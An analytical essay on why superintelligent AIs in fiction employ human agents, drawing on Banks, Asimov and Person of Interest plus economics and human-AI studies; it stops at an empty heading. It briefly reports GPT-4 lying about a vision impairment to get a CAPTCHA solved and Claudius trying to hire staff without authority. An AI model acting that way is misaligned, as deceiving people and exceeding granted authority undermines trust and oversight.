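# Why Superintelligent AIs in Fiction Still Use Human Agents

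## The question, the three main works, and how to test a reason

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Science fiction writers often give such a machine human agents, people who act in the world on its behalf, knowingly or not. Some are professional spies or soldiers. Others include a mathematician, a champion games-player and a burnt-out CIA man living on the street. The machine could usually out-think its agent easily, and the writer makes this clear.

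If the machine can do everything better, why does it send a person? Readers notice this problem, so most writers supply an in-story reason, meaning an explanation that holds within the fictional world. The machine may have no body, its makers may have forbidden it to act, the locals might riot at the sight of a robot, or it may believe that certain choices belong to humans. The better reasons would still hold however clever the machine became, while the weaker ones fail once somebody asks why a machine that can run a civilisation can't do something as simple as opening a door.

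### The three works

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about the Culture in nine novels and a few shorter pieces, published between 1987 and 2012. In an interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011), he described it as a civilisation of humans and machines, about nine thousand years old, that has ended scarcity and spread thinly across the galaxy. Most of its people live on Orbitals, enormous ring-shaped habitats. Its ordinary robots, the drones, are generally a little cleverer than its humans and have the same rights. Far above both are the Minds, the superintelligent AIs that run the ships and habitats, and to whom humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture is influential in the galaxy but not dominant, and it interferes in less developed societies for what it considers their own good. Its Contact section deals with other civilisations,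 and Special Circumstances is Contact's covert-action branch. Most of the human agents work for Special Circumstances. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored Culture games-player is blackmailed into competing in a tournament that decides who will rule a brutal empire. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the agent is Cheradenine Zakalwe, a mercenary from outside the Culture who fights in other people's wars on its behalf.

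R. Daneel Olivaw (the R. stands for "robot") was created by the American writer Isaac Asimov. He first appears in *The Caves of Steel*, serialised in a magazine in 1953 and published as a book in 1954, as the partner of a New York detective named Elijah Baley. He looks exactly like one of his builders, and strangers take him for a man. Like Asimov's other robots, he obeys the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids him to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. At this stage he is hardly a superintelligence, and Baley solves the novel's murder. By the end of *Robots and Empire* (1985), he can influence minds as well as read emotions, and he has formulated the Zeroth Law, which extends the same protection to humanity as a whole. He then spends thousands of years steering human history under false names. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he persuades the mathematician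 Hari Seldon to turn psychohistory, a science for predicting the behaviour of whole populations, into a practical tool. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set much later, a traveller named Golan Trevize finds him on the Moon.

The third AI is the Machine, from the television series *Person of Interest*, which Jonathan Nolan created and CBS broadcast from 2011 to 2016. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, built it for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It searches camera feeds and electronic communications for signs that someone is planning to kill. The government cares only about terrorism, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA operative, to help him prevent everyday murders. The Machine gives the two men only a social security number, which may belong to the victim or to the killer. In later seasons the Machine hides itself from the government, speaks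 directly to one chosen human (a hacker called Root) and recruits operatives of its own. It also gains a rival AI, Samaritan, which lacks the restrictions Finch built into the Machine but also works through people. In an October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, Nolan gave a lower bound for the Machine's intelligence, saying that to deduce a person's motives "you would need a machine at least as smart as a human being".

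These AIs differ greatly in ability. A Mind can run a habitat of billions while chatting with millions of its residents, and no AI in Asimov or *Person of Interest* can do nearly as much. A reason for using human agents that would be silly for a Mind might be a good one for the Machine in the show's first season.

### The writer's reasons

Besides the in-story reason, there is the author's reason for putting people in the plot, such as giving readers a hero they can follow. Banks explained his in a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), then a doctoral researcher working on the Culture. He recalled inventing the whole civilisation as a "single-use solution to a particular problem". He was preparing to write *Use of Weapons* and wanted Zakalwe, an extraordinarily gifted warrior, to be on the side of the good guys, which is awkward for someone whose talent is war. So he invented the Culture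 as Zakalwe's employer, a decent society that produced few warriors itself and was willing to use people like him for its "dirty but justified work".

Banks invented Zakalwe before he came up with most of the reasons a civilisation run by enormously intelligent machines might want a mercenary. In the first draft, from 1974, the Culture was only a backdrop, there to show that Zakalwe worked for the right people. Banks told Roberts that everything else collected around that nucleus afterwards.

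Some of those reasons turned out rather solid. Banks had to justify the dirty work, so he decided that the Culture must be able to prove, with statistics, that its interference generally did good. This requirement constrains the characters and lets a reader ask whether a particular mission was worth it. In *Look to Windward* (2000), for example, the Culture's interference caused a civil war by mistake.

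His other reason for human agents was readability. Most of the Culture, he told Conyers, is tens of trillions of people and machines having a lovely time, and this "would be boring to write and read about". So he set his stories at the edges, where there are adventures and explosions. In the same interview he said that machines in the Culture do everything better than humans "except be human", and that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a person about. So he knew he had designed a world with very little need for human effort and was writing adventure novels in it. A plot with only Minds would also be difficult, since some space battles in the series are over in microseconds. Banks did give the ships long conversations with one another in *Excession* (1996), so it can be done, but even that book has human characters with a love story gone wrong.

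Asimov's case has a similar history, though the steps were different. He wrote the original Foundation stories in the 1940s. They have no robots, and Seldon is already the founder of psychohistory. *The Caves of Steel* was a separate project. Asimov joined the two series decades later and put Daneel behind Seldon's career. By then the published stories had already credited Seldon with psychohistory, so any account of Daneel's role had to leave room for a human mathematician.

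Nolan gave both kinds of reason in a single answer. When Smithsonian magazine's interviewer asked why the Machine works as it does, he admitted that so little information makes "a great jumping-off point for a nice piece of drama". He then said that he and his colleagues had asked how anyone could build such a thing and be sure that nobody would use it against political rivals, and that a sealed box seemed the simplest answer. A conscientious engineer in Finch's position might well choose a sealed box for the second reason alone.

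So an author's reason does not make the in-story reason false. A crime writer may make it snow to keep the suspects in the country house, but within the story the snow really does block the road. The author's reason does explain why weak in-story reasons get written. The writer has already decided to send a person on the mission, and can stop looking for an excuse as soon as one seems plausible enough for the scene. The number of fictional machines with human agents is also very poor evidence that such a machine would need any, because the writers would have included people regardless.

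An author decides both how capable a machine is and whether it needs a human agent, and the two decisions can conflict. If Banks writes that the Minds need Zakalwe, then they need him in the story, but a reader can still check whether that need is consistent with the abilities Banks gives them.

### Four questions and three verdicts

Four questions do most of the checking.

1. Could the machine do the job itself, as well as the person does it?
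2. Could it make a substitute that passes for a human?
3. Could it remove the condition that creates the need for a person?
4. Does the reason depend on what the machine values?

The standard in each case is the ability that the story claims for its machine. The definition of superintelligence above covers only intellectual tasks, so a superintelligent machine can still have no hands. That would be a capability gap, meaning something people can do that the machine cannot do or does worse. But a machine better at engineering than any engineer would probably be able to get hands.

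There is also a respectable economic argument that a machine better than people at everything could still employ them. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage. The surgeon, however, cannot build another surgeon or a cheap typing device. A machine that can build copies of itself or cheap specialized devices will employ a person only if the person costs less overall than what it could build instead. That condition is hard to meet in the Culture, where simple machines do nearly all the routine work and the Minds run everything else with a fraction of their attention.

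To see how the questions work together, suppose an AI looks after a city's archives and employs a locksmith to open old strongrooms whose keys are missing. A writer could explain in several ways why the AI uses a locksmith.

Suppose an AI needs a locksmith because it has no hands. It could eventually build a device to pick locks, which wouldn't have to pass for a human because a lock opens to anyone with the right tools. It could also replace the old locks with electronic ones. Whether it keeps using the locksmith depends on price, not on the AI's values. If, to take invented figures, he charges £100 a door and the device would cost £50,000 to design and build and nothing to run, he is cheaper for fewer than 500 doors and the device is cheaper for more. A more capable AI would design the device for less, so it would break even after fewer doors. This reason for using a human therefore fails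 as capability grows.

Now suppose the AI does have hands, but the law allows only a licensed human to open a strongroom, and an inspector comes to watch. Being able to pick the lock doesn't help the AI. It could send an android with a forged licence, though whether that worked would depend on how good the inspector is, or it could persuade the council to change the law. If the inspector is sharp and the council stubborn, the locksmith keeps his job however skilled the AI becomes at locks, and the verdict is that the reason holds while some outside condition lasts. It is easy to give this verdict too readily. An AI clever enough to outwit the council will not face that law for long unless something it cannot easily shift, such as another AI of similar ability, upholds the law. The AI might also be able to cheat but unwilling to, in which case the reason depends on what the AI values.

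Finally, suppose the strongrooms hold private family papers, and the AI thinks a person from the city ought to decide, door by door, whether to open them. It could pick the locks, send an android or change the law, but it does none of these because it wants the locksmith to decide. The AI already has every ability it needs, so this reason holds at any level of capability, provided the machine has certain values.

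This last kind of reason is the strongest, but also the easiest to abuse, because a writer can excuse anything a machine does by saying it wants to do it. Checking how the machine behaves in the rest of the story guards against this. If the archive AI leaves the decision to the locksmith but also lies to him about what is behind the door, then it doesn't value his judgement very much, and the writer still needs to explain why he is there.

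## Human insight the machine is said to lack

A writer who has already decided to send a person can claim that the person notices things the machine misses. The locksmith at the city archive might know that an old door hides a second lock before he touches it, and the AI can't work out how. This is a capability gap like the lack of hands, but it lies in judgement, where a superintelligence should be ahead. The word *practically* in the definition allows a few exceptions, and writers usually choose intuition or an understanding of other people.

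### The Referers

Banks relied on human intuition in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel. The Culture is at war with the Idirans, an expansionist religious species. A newly built Mind escapes the destruction of its ship and hides in the tunnels of Schar's World, a planet that godlike beings have closed to both sides. The Idirans send Horza, a shape-changing mercenary who hates thinking machines, to fetch it. Far from the fighting, Fal 'Ngeestra, a Culture woman recovering from a broken leg, is thinking about the same problem. She and an elderly drone called Jase discuss why the Mind didn't destroy itself, and attribute it to the survival instinct that most living things have.

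Fal is a Referer, one of a few dozen people among the Culture's trillions whose intuition can match the conclusions of the Minds. In *Rage Against the Machines*, a master's thesis on the novel, Riisgaard writes that Fal's intellect both baffles and fascinates the machines she works with. Fal is an oddity even within the story, because the Culture considers itself a rational society and has therefore put its trust in machines over human brains.

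A sceptical Mind would first want to rule out luck. Suppose, for example, that ten trillion people each call 38 coin tosses. About 36 of them will get every toss right by chance. The Minds could check by asking the same people new questions, since the lucky ones would get about half of them wrong. Banks clearly means Fal's gift to be real, but in a population that large, a few dozen astonishing records are not much evidence of a gift.

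A reader asked Iain M. Banks why the Referers matter a good deal in *Consider Phlebas*, get a passing allusion in *The Player of Games* and then disappear. In *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, published in 2010 on the website of the British science fiction magazine SFX, he called them "one of my weaker inventions". He said it was silly to think that, after thousands of years of artificial intelligence, the AIs couldn't do all this themselves. He had covered himself slightly by mentioning in the novel that the Minds were studying how the Referers managed it, but he was never comfortable with them. His explanation within the story was that the Minds got better at this sort of thing and no longer need the help.

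That explanation fits the third of the four questions, whether the machine could remove the cause of its need. Fal's brain is a physical object that produces good guesses. A Mind can question her for years, compare her guesses with what happened and look for whatever she is picking up on. Her advantage would last only if no amount of study could uncover how she does it, and Banks gave no reason to think so.

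The later novels make the Referer's position worse, because even one who was always right would be useless in a battle that ended before she had heard the question. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) collects examples from *Excession* of how fast the machines think. One drone checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and reflects on its situation in under two seconds. A month feels to a drone like a series of life sentences. Most Culture humans have a neural lace, an implant that gives them perfect recall and access to databases, but Fetlińska argues that they still can't match the machines, because a brain has to fit in a skull and runs on slow neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

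Riisgaard suggests that the Minds may also enjoy meeting a few biological people who can keep up with them. That would be a good reason to seek Fal's company however capable the Minds were, but it doesn't make her answers necessary. Asimov's Golan Trevize has a similar knack for being right on too little evidence, though the robots want a decision from him rather than information.

### A detective who knows his city

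Asimov's earlier version of the claim is easier to defend, because the Daneel of *The Caves of Steel* is only about as clever as a good human detective. The partners were rivals in the original idea for the novel. Asimov recalled in a 1983 introduction that Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, had proposed a murder in an overpopulated world and a detective whose robot partner will replace him if he fails. In the first chapter, Baley's boss, Commissioner Julius Enderby, asks him to work with the robot but to make sure he solves the case himself.

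The victim, Roj Sarton, is a Spacer, a person from one of the rich planets that Earth people settled long ago. The Spacers have an outpost beside New York and want to change how Earth lives, but they know little about its inhabitants. Crowds distress them and they fear catching diseases, so Sarton built Daneel to walk among the people of the City and gather the data about them that both he and the Spacers lack.

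The ignorance shows in the novel's third chapter, when Baley and Daneel come across a shoe shop where a customer is loudly refusing to let a robot serve her. An angry crowd has gathered. Daneel has the manager open the doors, draws his blaster and threatens to shoot, and the crowd breaks up. Baley is appalled and warns him never to do it again. In the account on Daily Kos, a political website with a science fiction column, Daneel doesn't see the problem, since he has upheld the law and nobody is hurt. He tells Baley that he would never have fired. According to the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes, he couldn't have, because his type of blaster couldn't be loaded.

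A student essay on City Tech OpenLab, a college website, describes what Baley understands and Daneel doesn't. Daneel reasons from the rules that the customers must accept the shop's robots because they are registered. Baley knows how much these people hate robots, and he is afraid somebody will notice that Daneel is one. The essay asks what Daneel, who had no other plan, would have done if the crowd had charged.

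Still, Daneel's threat worked, and he predicted the crowd correctly. But one success is weak evidence about a bluff. If, say, it worked nine times in ten, and the tenth time the crowd tore Daneel apart and found out what he was, Baley would be right to object even when it worked. That evening Baley's wife comes home frightened by gossip about a Spacer robot who looks like a man and works with the police, and she expects a riot if people learn that he is in her home. The gossip may be unrelated to the shoe shop, but it shows that Baley was right about the danger.

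The murder is a better example of two minds complementing each other. The killer needed a blaster in Spacetown, but the guards at the entrance from New York would have found it. Daneel points out that the City has about five hundred other exits, so the killer could have walked across country. Baley thinks this is impossible, because City people are so used to living under a roof that none of them would go out under the open sky. Each is partly right, because Enderby, the killer, had a robot carry the gun across the open ground for him. A detective with only one of these insights would have either looked for a man who walked or ruled out the route.

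Baley's advantage over Daneel at the end is that he has known Enderby since college. Enderby wears glasses, which are rare, and in his nervousness he dropped and broke them before the shooting. Unable to see properly, he killed Sarton when he meant to destroy Daneel, who looks just like Sarton. In the first chapter, Baley notices the new glasses and pictures Enderby polishing the old pair and dropping them on hearing of the murder. This guess fits Enderby's character, though it gets the timing wrong. Daneel could have learned Enderby's character too by spending as long with him.

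Baley's intuition also fails him badly twice, and any account of what human insight adds has to include these failures. He first accuses Daneel of being a human in disguise, and Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1953* recounts that Daneel answers by showing what lies under the skin of his arm. Baley then decides that Daneel must lack the First Law. SuperSummary's *The Caves of Steel* describes a roboticist laughing at this and saying that he can check on the spot.

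Baley also makes a grander claim. Arguing with a Medievalist, a member of the movement that hates robots and longs for the old days, he says that robots are calculating machines with no feeling for art or beauty, according to the Asimov Wiki. But events in the novel cast doubt on this. Daneel starts the case believing that justice is whatever exists when the laws are enforced. Baley tells him the Gospel story of the woman taken in adultery, and on the last page Daneel tells Enderby to go and sin no more. Within a few days, Daneel has begun to develop an insight that Baley thought robots would always lack, and he is far less capable at this point than when he later steers a galactic empire.

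### When a weaker judge still helps

Baley was useful because his mistakes were different from Daneel's. That condition has an exact form.

Suppose a machine and a person both estimate the same quantity, such as the number of people in a crowd who will charge if someone threatens them. Neither is biased, so their errors average out at zero. The typical size of the machine's error (its standard deviation) is s_A, and the person's is s_H. The correlation r measures how far the two sets of errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. The combined estimate gives the person a weight w and the machine the rest, 1 − w. The variance of its error, which is the average squared error, is then:

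w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_A·s_H

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (s_A² − r·s_A·s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H)

The denominator is positive unless the two make identical errors, so the fraction has the same sign as its numerator, which is positive only if r is less than s_A/s_H. A person who is worse than the machine therefore deserves some weight as long as the correlation between their errors is smaller than the ratio of the machine's error to the person's.

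Take invented sizes of 1 for the machine and 4 for the person, so that the threshold is 0.25.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight for the person | Cut in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

If a person's typical error is four times the machine's, combining their estimates reduces the machine's error variance by only about 6%, even when their errors are independent. That benefit disappears if the errors have a correlation of 0.25. Above that, the best weight on the person's answer is negative. The machine then does best by moving slightly away from that answer, using it as a clue to the mistake they share rather than as the insight that fiction credits to humans.

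The gain shrinks quickly as the machine improves. If a Mind's errors were a thousand times smaller than Fal's, and independent of hers, her judgment should get about a millionth of the weight. A correlation of just 0.001 between their errors would reduce that to zero. Errors are rarely that independent, because the same misleading evidence can fool both judges. The Minds may also have inherited some human blind spots. Fetlińska cites a passage in *Look to Windward* in which the Culture's AIs reflect the character of the species that made them, while AIs built without that inheritance leave the material universe almost at once.

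These are averages, though, and a judge who is worse on average can be better on some kinds of question. If the machine can tell which questions those are, it should leave them to the person. On this view, Baley should have handled the shoe shop, even if Daneel was the better judge of most other things. A writer can probably best defend a human adviser by naming the subject on which the person is better and showing how the machine knows it. The weakness of this defence is that a machine that can find its own blind spot has already taken the first step towards removing it.

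### Chess teams, doctors and forecasters

In chess, human players could for a while help computers that were stronger than they were. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. A 2005 online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with ordinary PCs. They were skilled at using several chess programs together and knowing when to trust each one. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the player's own strength.

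Mixed teams still won such events as late as 2014, but chess programs kept improving. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about a move, nearly all games now end in draws. This doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing, since good play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway. It does mean that a human contribution has almost nowhere to show itself. (Gurgeh's skill at games can't be the whole reason the Culture sends him to play in an alien tournament, then.)

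*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it beat people alone by 0.64. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

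With the best weight, the formula never gives a worse result than the machine alone. But in most of these experiments a person made the final decision, and people don't know the best weight. In the invented example with independent errors, the person helps only while their share stays below about 12%. If they give both estimates equal weight, the error variance is 4.25 times the machine's alone. Someone who trusts their own judgement a little too much can therefore easily make the result worse. Most of the experiments tested systems much weaker than current ones, but it is still hard to know when to overrule a better judge.

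Two trials in medicine used a stronger system, OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now old. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the benefit it could have given them. A 2025 trial by some of the same researchers gave 92 physicians harder questions about how to treat and manage patients. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and roughly the same as GPT-4 alone, so neither trial clearly showed that doctors improved on what GPT-4 could do by itself.

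The evidence from forecasting seemed more favorable to people, at least in late 2025. A technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater described its AIA Forecaster, an AI system that searches the news and estimates the probability of future events. On one public benchmark, the system matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. The machine was the weaker judge here and still improved the stronger one, as the formula allows. The market's traders may well have been using AI too. Results like this also go out of date quickly, and a better AI forecaster would need the traders less.

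The evidence favours a moderate version of the claim. People have helped machines that were about as capable as they were, or less capable, and have helped less as the machines surpassed them. None of these people came close to matching Fal, who keeps pace with a machine vastly cleverer than every other human.

### What only the person knows

Even a superintelligent machine can need human agents, because people know things that nobody has told it. However intelligent it is, it can't deduce which of two identical envelopes someone put money in. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy relies on is scattered among individuals, who each know the circumstances of their own time and place. No planner can collect it all, however intelligent. In the same way, a doctor's patient knows where it hurts, and Asimov's detective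 Elijah Baley knows how the City smells and what its people are ashamed of.

An experiment with professional radiologists supports part of this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions didn't reliably do so, because the radiologists combined them badly with their own judgement. The AI hadn't seen the history, so the radiologists had information it lacked. That advantage would shrink if the AI were given the history too.

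Getting information out of people can be difficult. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in under 35% of cases, no better than a control group without them. Many left out important details, and some ignored the models' good suggestions. A better interviewer would have asked about the missing details, and machines can get better at this.

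By the standards these stories set for their machines, most private knowledge would not stay private for long once surveillance equipment was installed. Baley knows which streets are dangerous after a riot, but a machine with cameras would identify them by the evening. Learning people's habits would take longer, perhaps a few weeks of watching. Plans are harder to see, but the Machine in *Person of Interest* detects murder plans that the killers presumably thought were private. Even the Daneel of 1954 carries a sensor that picks up emotions from brain waves.

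Wishes are the hardest case, because some of them don't exist until someone has to choose. A person who has never thought about whether to live by the sea has no settled answer for a machine to discover, though it might still predict what they would say, perhaps better than they could. The Minds could go further and read the answer from the brain, but in *Excession* they find this disgusting and shun the one ship that does it. Thoughts stay private in the Culture because the Minds choose to leave them alone, so this part of the reason belongs under the fourth question, about what the machine values.

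Even if people always knew something the machine did not, that would only give it a reason to ask them questions, which does not justify sending them anywhere. Daneel could have spent a week learning about crowds from Baley and then gone to the shoe shop alone.

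## Physical work, remote places and distrust of machines

Daneel could have walked to the shoe shop alone. Most AIs that employ people in fiction can't walk, so writers often explain the human agent by saying that the machine can't get to where something has to happen. Another explanation is that the machine can get there but nobody will listen to it.

### Hands, signatures and money

The Machine in *Person of Interest* has no body, so John Reese does its physical work. In a typical episode he follows a stranger, breaks into a flat, questions someone who doesn't want to talk and shoots a gunman in the knee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), lists similar abilities that a real agent gains by hiring a person: driving, moving objects and meeting people.

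Human agents also give a machine legal standing. Contracts, leases and bank accounts need a person or registered company that a court can hold responsible, and a program is neither. Robots would not solve this problem, but the machine could arrange a front company or a forged identity by phone. A machine as clever as those in these stories could probably get both robots and legal standing, though it might need people to assemble the first robot. Some jobs exist only because the makers restricted the machine, such as the work of the Machine's typists or speaking the password in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). Apart from these, engineering can make up for the machine's lack of a body.

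In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, drones are more physically capable than any human. In *Use of Weapons*, the drone that accompanies Zakalwe's handler, Diziet Sma, kills a band of armed attackers in moments with a small flying weapon, which appals her. The Minds must therefore want Zakalwe for something other than physical work.

### People who work for AI agents now

Real AI systems are closer to the Machine in its first season. In an early and famous test from 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 model could carry out plans in the world before its release. One plan required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and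 the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher operated the website on GPT-4's behalf, so the test is better evidence that the model could persuade a person to help than that it could carry out a task on its own. The worker's advantage at solving CAPTCHAs didn't last long. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their image-recognition software solved every picture challenge it was given by a widely used CAPTCHA system.

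In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers. When the shop needed restocking, Claudius sent a message asking for help, and someone from Andon Labs came to do it.

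Claudius was a bad shopkeeper. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15, and lost money. It also became confused about whether it had a body. On the morning of 1 April it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

By December Claudius had newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London, and had mostly stopped having weeks at a loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It still needed a great deal of human support. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. It had no means of paying suppliers, so a person checked each purchase. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire that employee as its security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage,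 though it had no authority to employ anyone.

Andon Labs has since let its agents recruit. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's AI-run café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

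Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where any AI agent can hire people, on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, agents hire them to make deliveries, take photos or attend events, and the pay comes in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups by July.

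Signing up is free, and workers far outnumbered jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. The listings had attracted about 51,000 applications, but only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker in the job. About a third of the 303 listings were posted through channels meant for software. People may have posted some of these, and programs using an ordinary browser may have posted some of the others, so it isn't clear how many of the customers were machines. The workers couldn't tell either, because nearly every listing described its poster as human.

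About 92% of the listings were open to people working remotely, which is odd for a site whose homepage claims that AI needs your body. A program could usually do a task that someone can do from any country, except that the customer wants a real person's account or identity attached to it. One of the two researchers applied for such a job, following a public Instagram page, did it and sent proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid. Similarly, in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing.

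The founders are more optimistic. In their company's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs them, they predict that AI will create more human work. They also report newer jobs, including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics firms. Some of that data may well help train the robots that would replace the workers.

### How fast robots are catching up

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its only human help was a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four of these tasks that both teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7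 took less than ten. The best model from August 2025 couldn't do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program walked the robot dog behind the ball but then knocked the ball around with too little control, and the human teams' programs had failed in the same way. People using a handheld controller had managed it after some practice by gently nudging the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked, so the robot itself can do the task.

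The comparison involves one robot and two human teams, and the company was testing its own model. It measures how quickly an AI can learn to use a robot that someone else built, and doesn't show that a robot could stack a fridge every day for a year. But the speed of the change is striking, and the company says it came from general improvement in the models, without any special effort on robotics.

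Automated driving is further along. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. A robot taxi pays for itself because it does the same kind of job all day. Errands are harder to automate profitably, even once a robot can do them. As with the locksmith, whether a robot is cheaper than a person depends on how much work there is. If a robot costs $1,000 a month to keep in a town (an invented figure), a person at $25 an errand is cheaper below 40 errands a month. An AI with two errands a month in each of a thousand towns would therefore keep hiring people long after robots could do the work.

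### Would a better machine still hire people?

A superintelligence would presumably make the robot cheaper. The surgeon who employs a typist suggests that people might keep their jobs even then, because of comparative advantage. The argument came up in a discussion of the Culture itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) complains that the Minds have taken over the role of main character from the humans. A reader replied in the comments that the same argument would give a sufficiently advanced AI a reason to tolerate people, and credited it to Adam Smith. (Economists usually credit David Ricardo, who applied it to trade between countries in 1817.)

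Another commenter gave an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, while the human gives up only one.

Suppose that the Mind wants 500 widgets and as many gadgets as possible. Alone, it spends half the year on widgets and makes 1,000 gadgets in the other half. If the human makes one of the widgets, the Mind saves a thousandth of a year, enough to make two more gadgets, and the total rises to 1,002. If the human made a gadget instead, the total would be only 1,001. Both gain if the Mind gives the human one and a half gadgets for the widget, because each then has half a gadget more than they would have had alone.

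The same commenter then explained why this might not save the human. People are made of matter that could go into making Minds. Two Minds together can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.

A human can use far fewer resources than a Mind and still not be worth them. Let *f* be the fraction of a Mind that could run on the human's food, space and energy. That fraction would make 1,000*f* widgets a year, and the human makes one, so the human is worth those resources only if *f* is less than a thousandth.

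| Fraction of a Mind that the upkeep could run | Widgets a year from that fraction | Effect of keeping the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4,000 | 0.25 | gain of 0.75 widgets |
| 1/1,000 | 1 | none |
| 1/100 | 10 | loss of 9 widgets |

If the human made gadgets, the limit would be 1/2,000. Choosing the right job therefore doubles the upkeep that a human can justify, but can't raise it further. For any list of jobs, the limit is the largest ratio of the human's output to the Mind's. The human is worth their upkeep if *f* is below that limit, which shrinks as the Mind improves. Ricardo could ignore this limit because England had no way of turning Portuguese workers into English ones.

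The limit disappears if the machine intends to support the human anyway, as the Minds do. The human then uses the same upkeep with or without the job, so a widget is a small bonus as long as managing the human doesn't take more resources than the widget saves. A Mind that spends more than a thousandth of a year, about eight and three-quarter hours, explaining the job and correcting mistakes would do better to make the widget itself.

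Economists disagree about which version applies to real AI. In *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), the economist and blogger Noah Smith argued that computing power will remain scarce, so people will reserve it for its most valuable uses. That could leave well-paid work for humans even if AI could do it better. He accepted that this could fail if AI and people compete for the same resources, such as energy. Pascual Restrepo was more pessimistic in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. In the widget calculation, this would limit the human's wage to what a thousandth of a Mind would earn.

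Most of this disagreement is about whether computing power stays scarce, not about Ricardo's logic. The Culture has ended scarcity, so supporting a human takes nothing from the Minds. But the Minds also have no shortage of goods that human work could relieve, so comparative advantage doesn't explain why they would send a human on a mission.

### Places where the machine can't think

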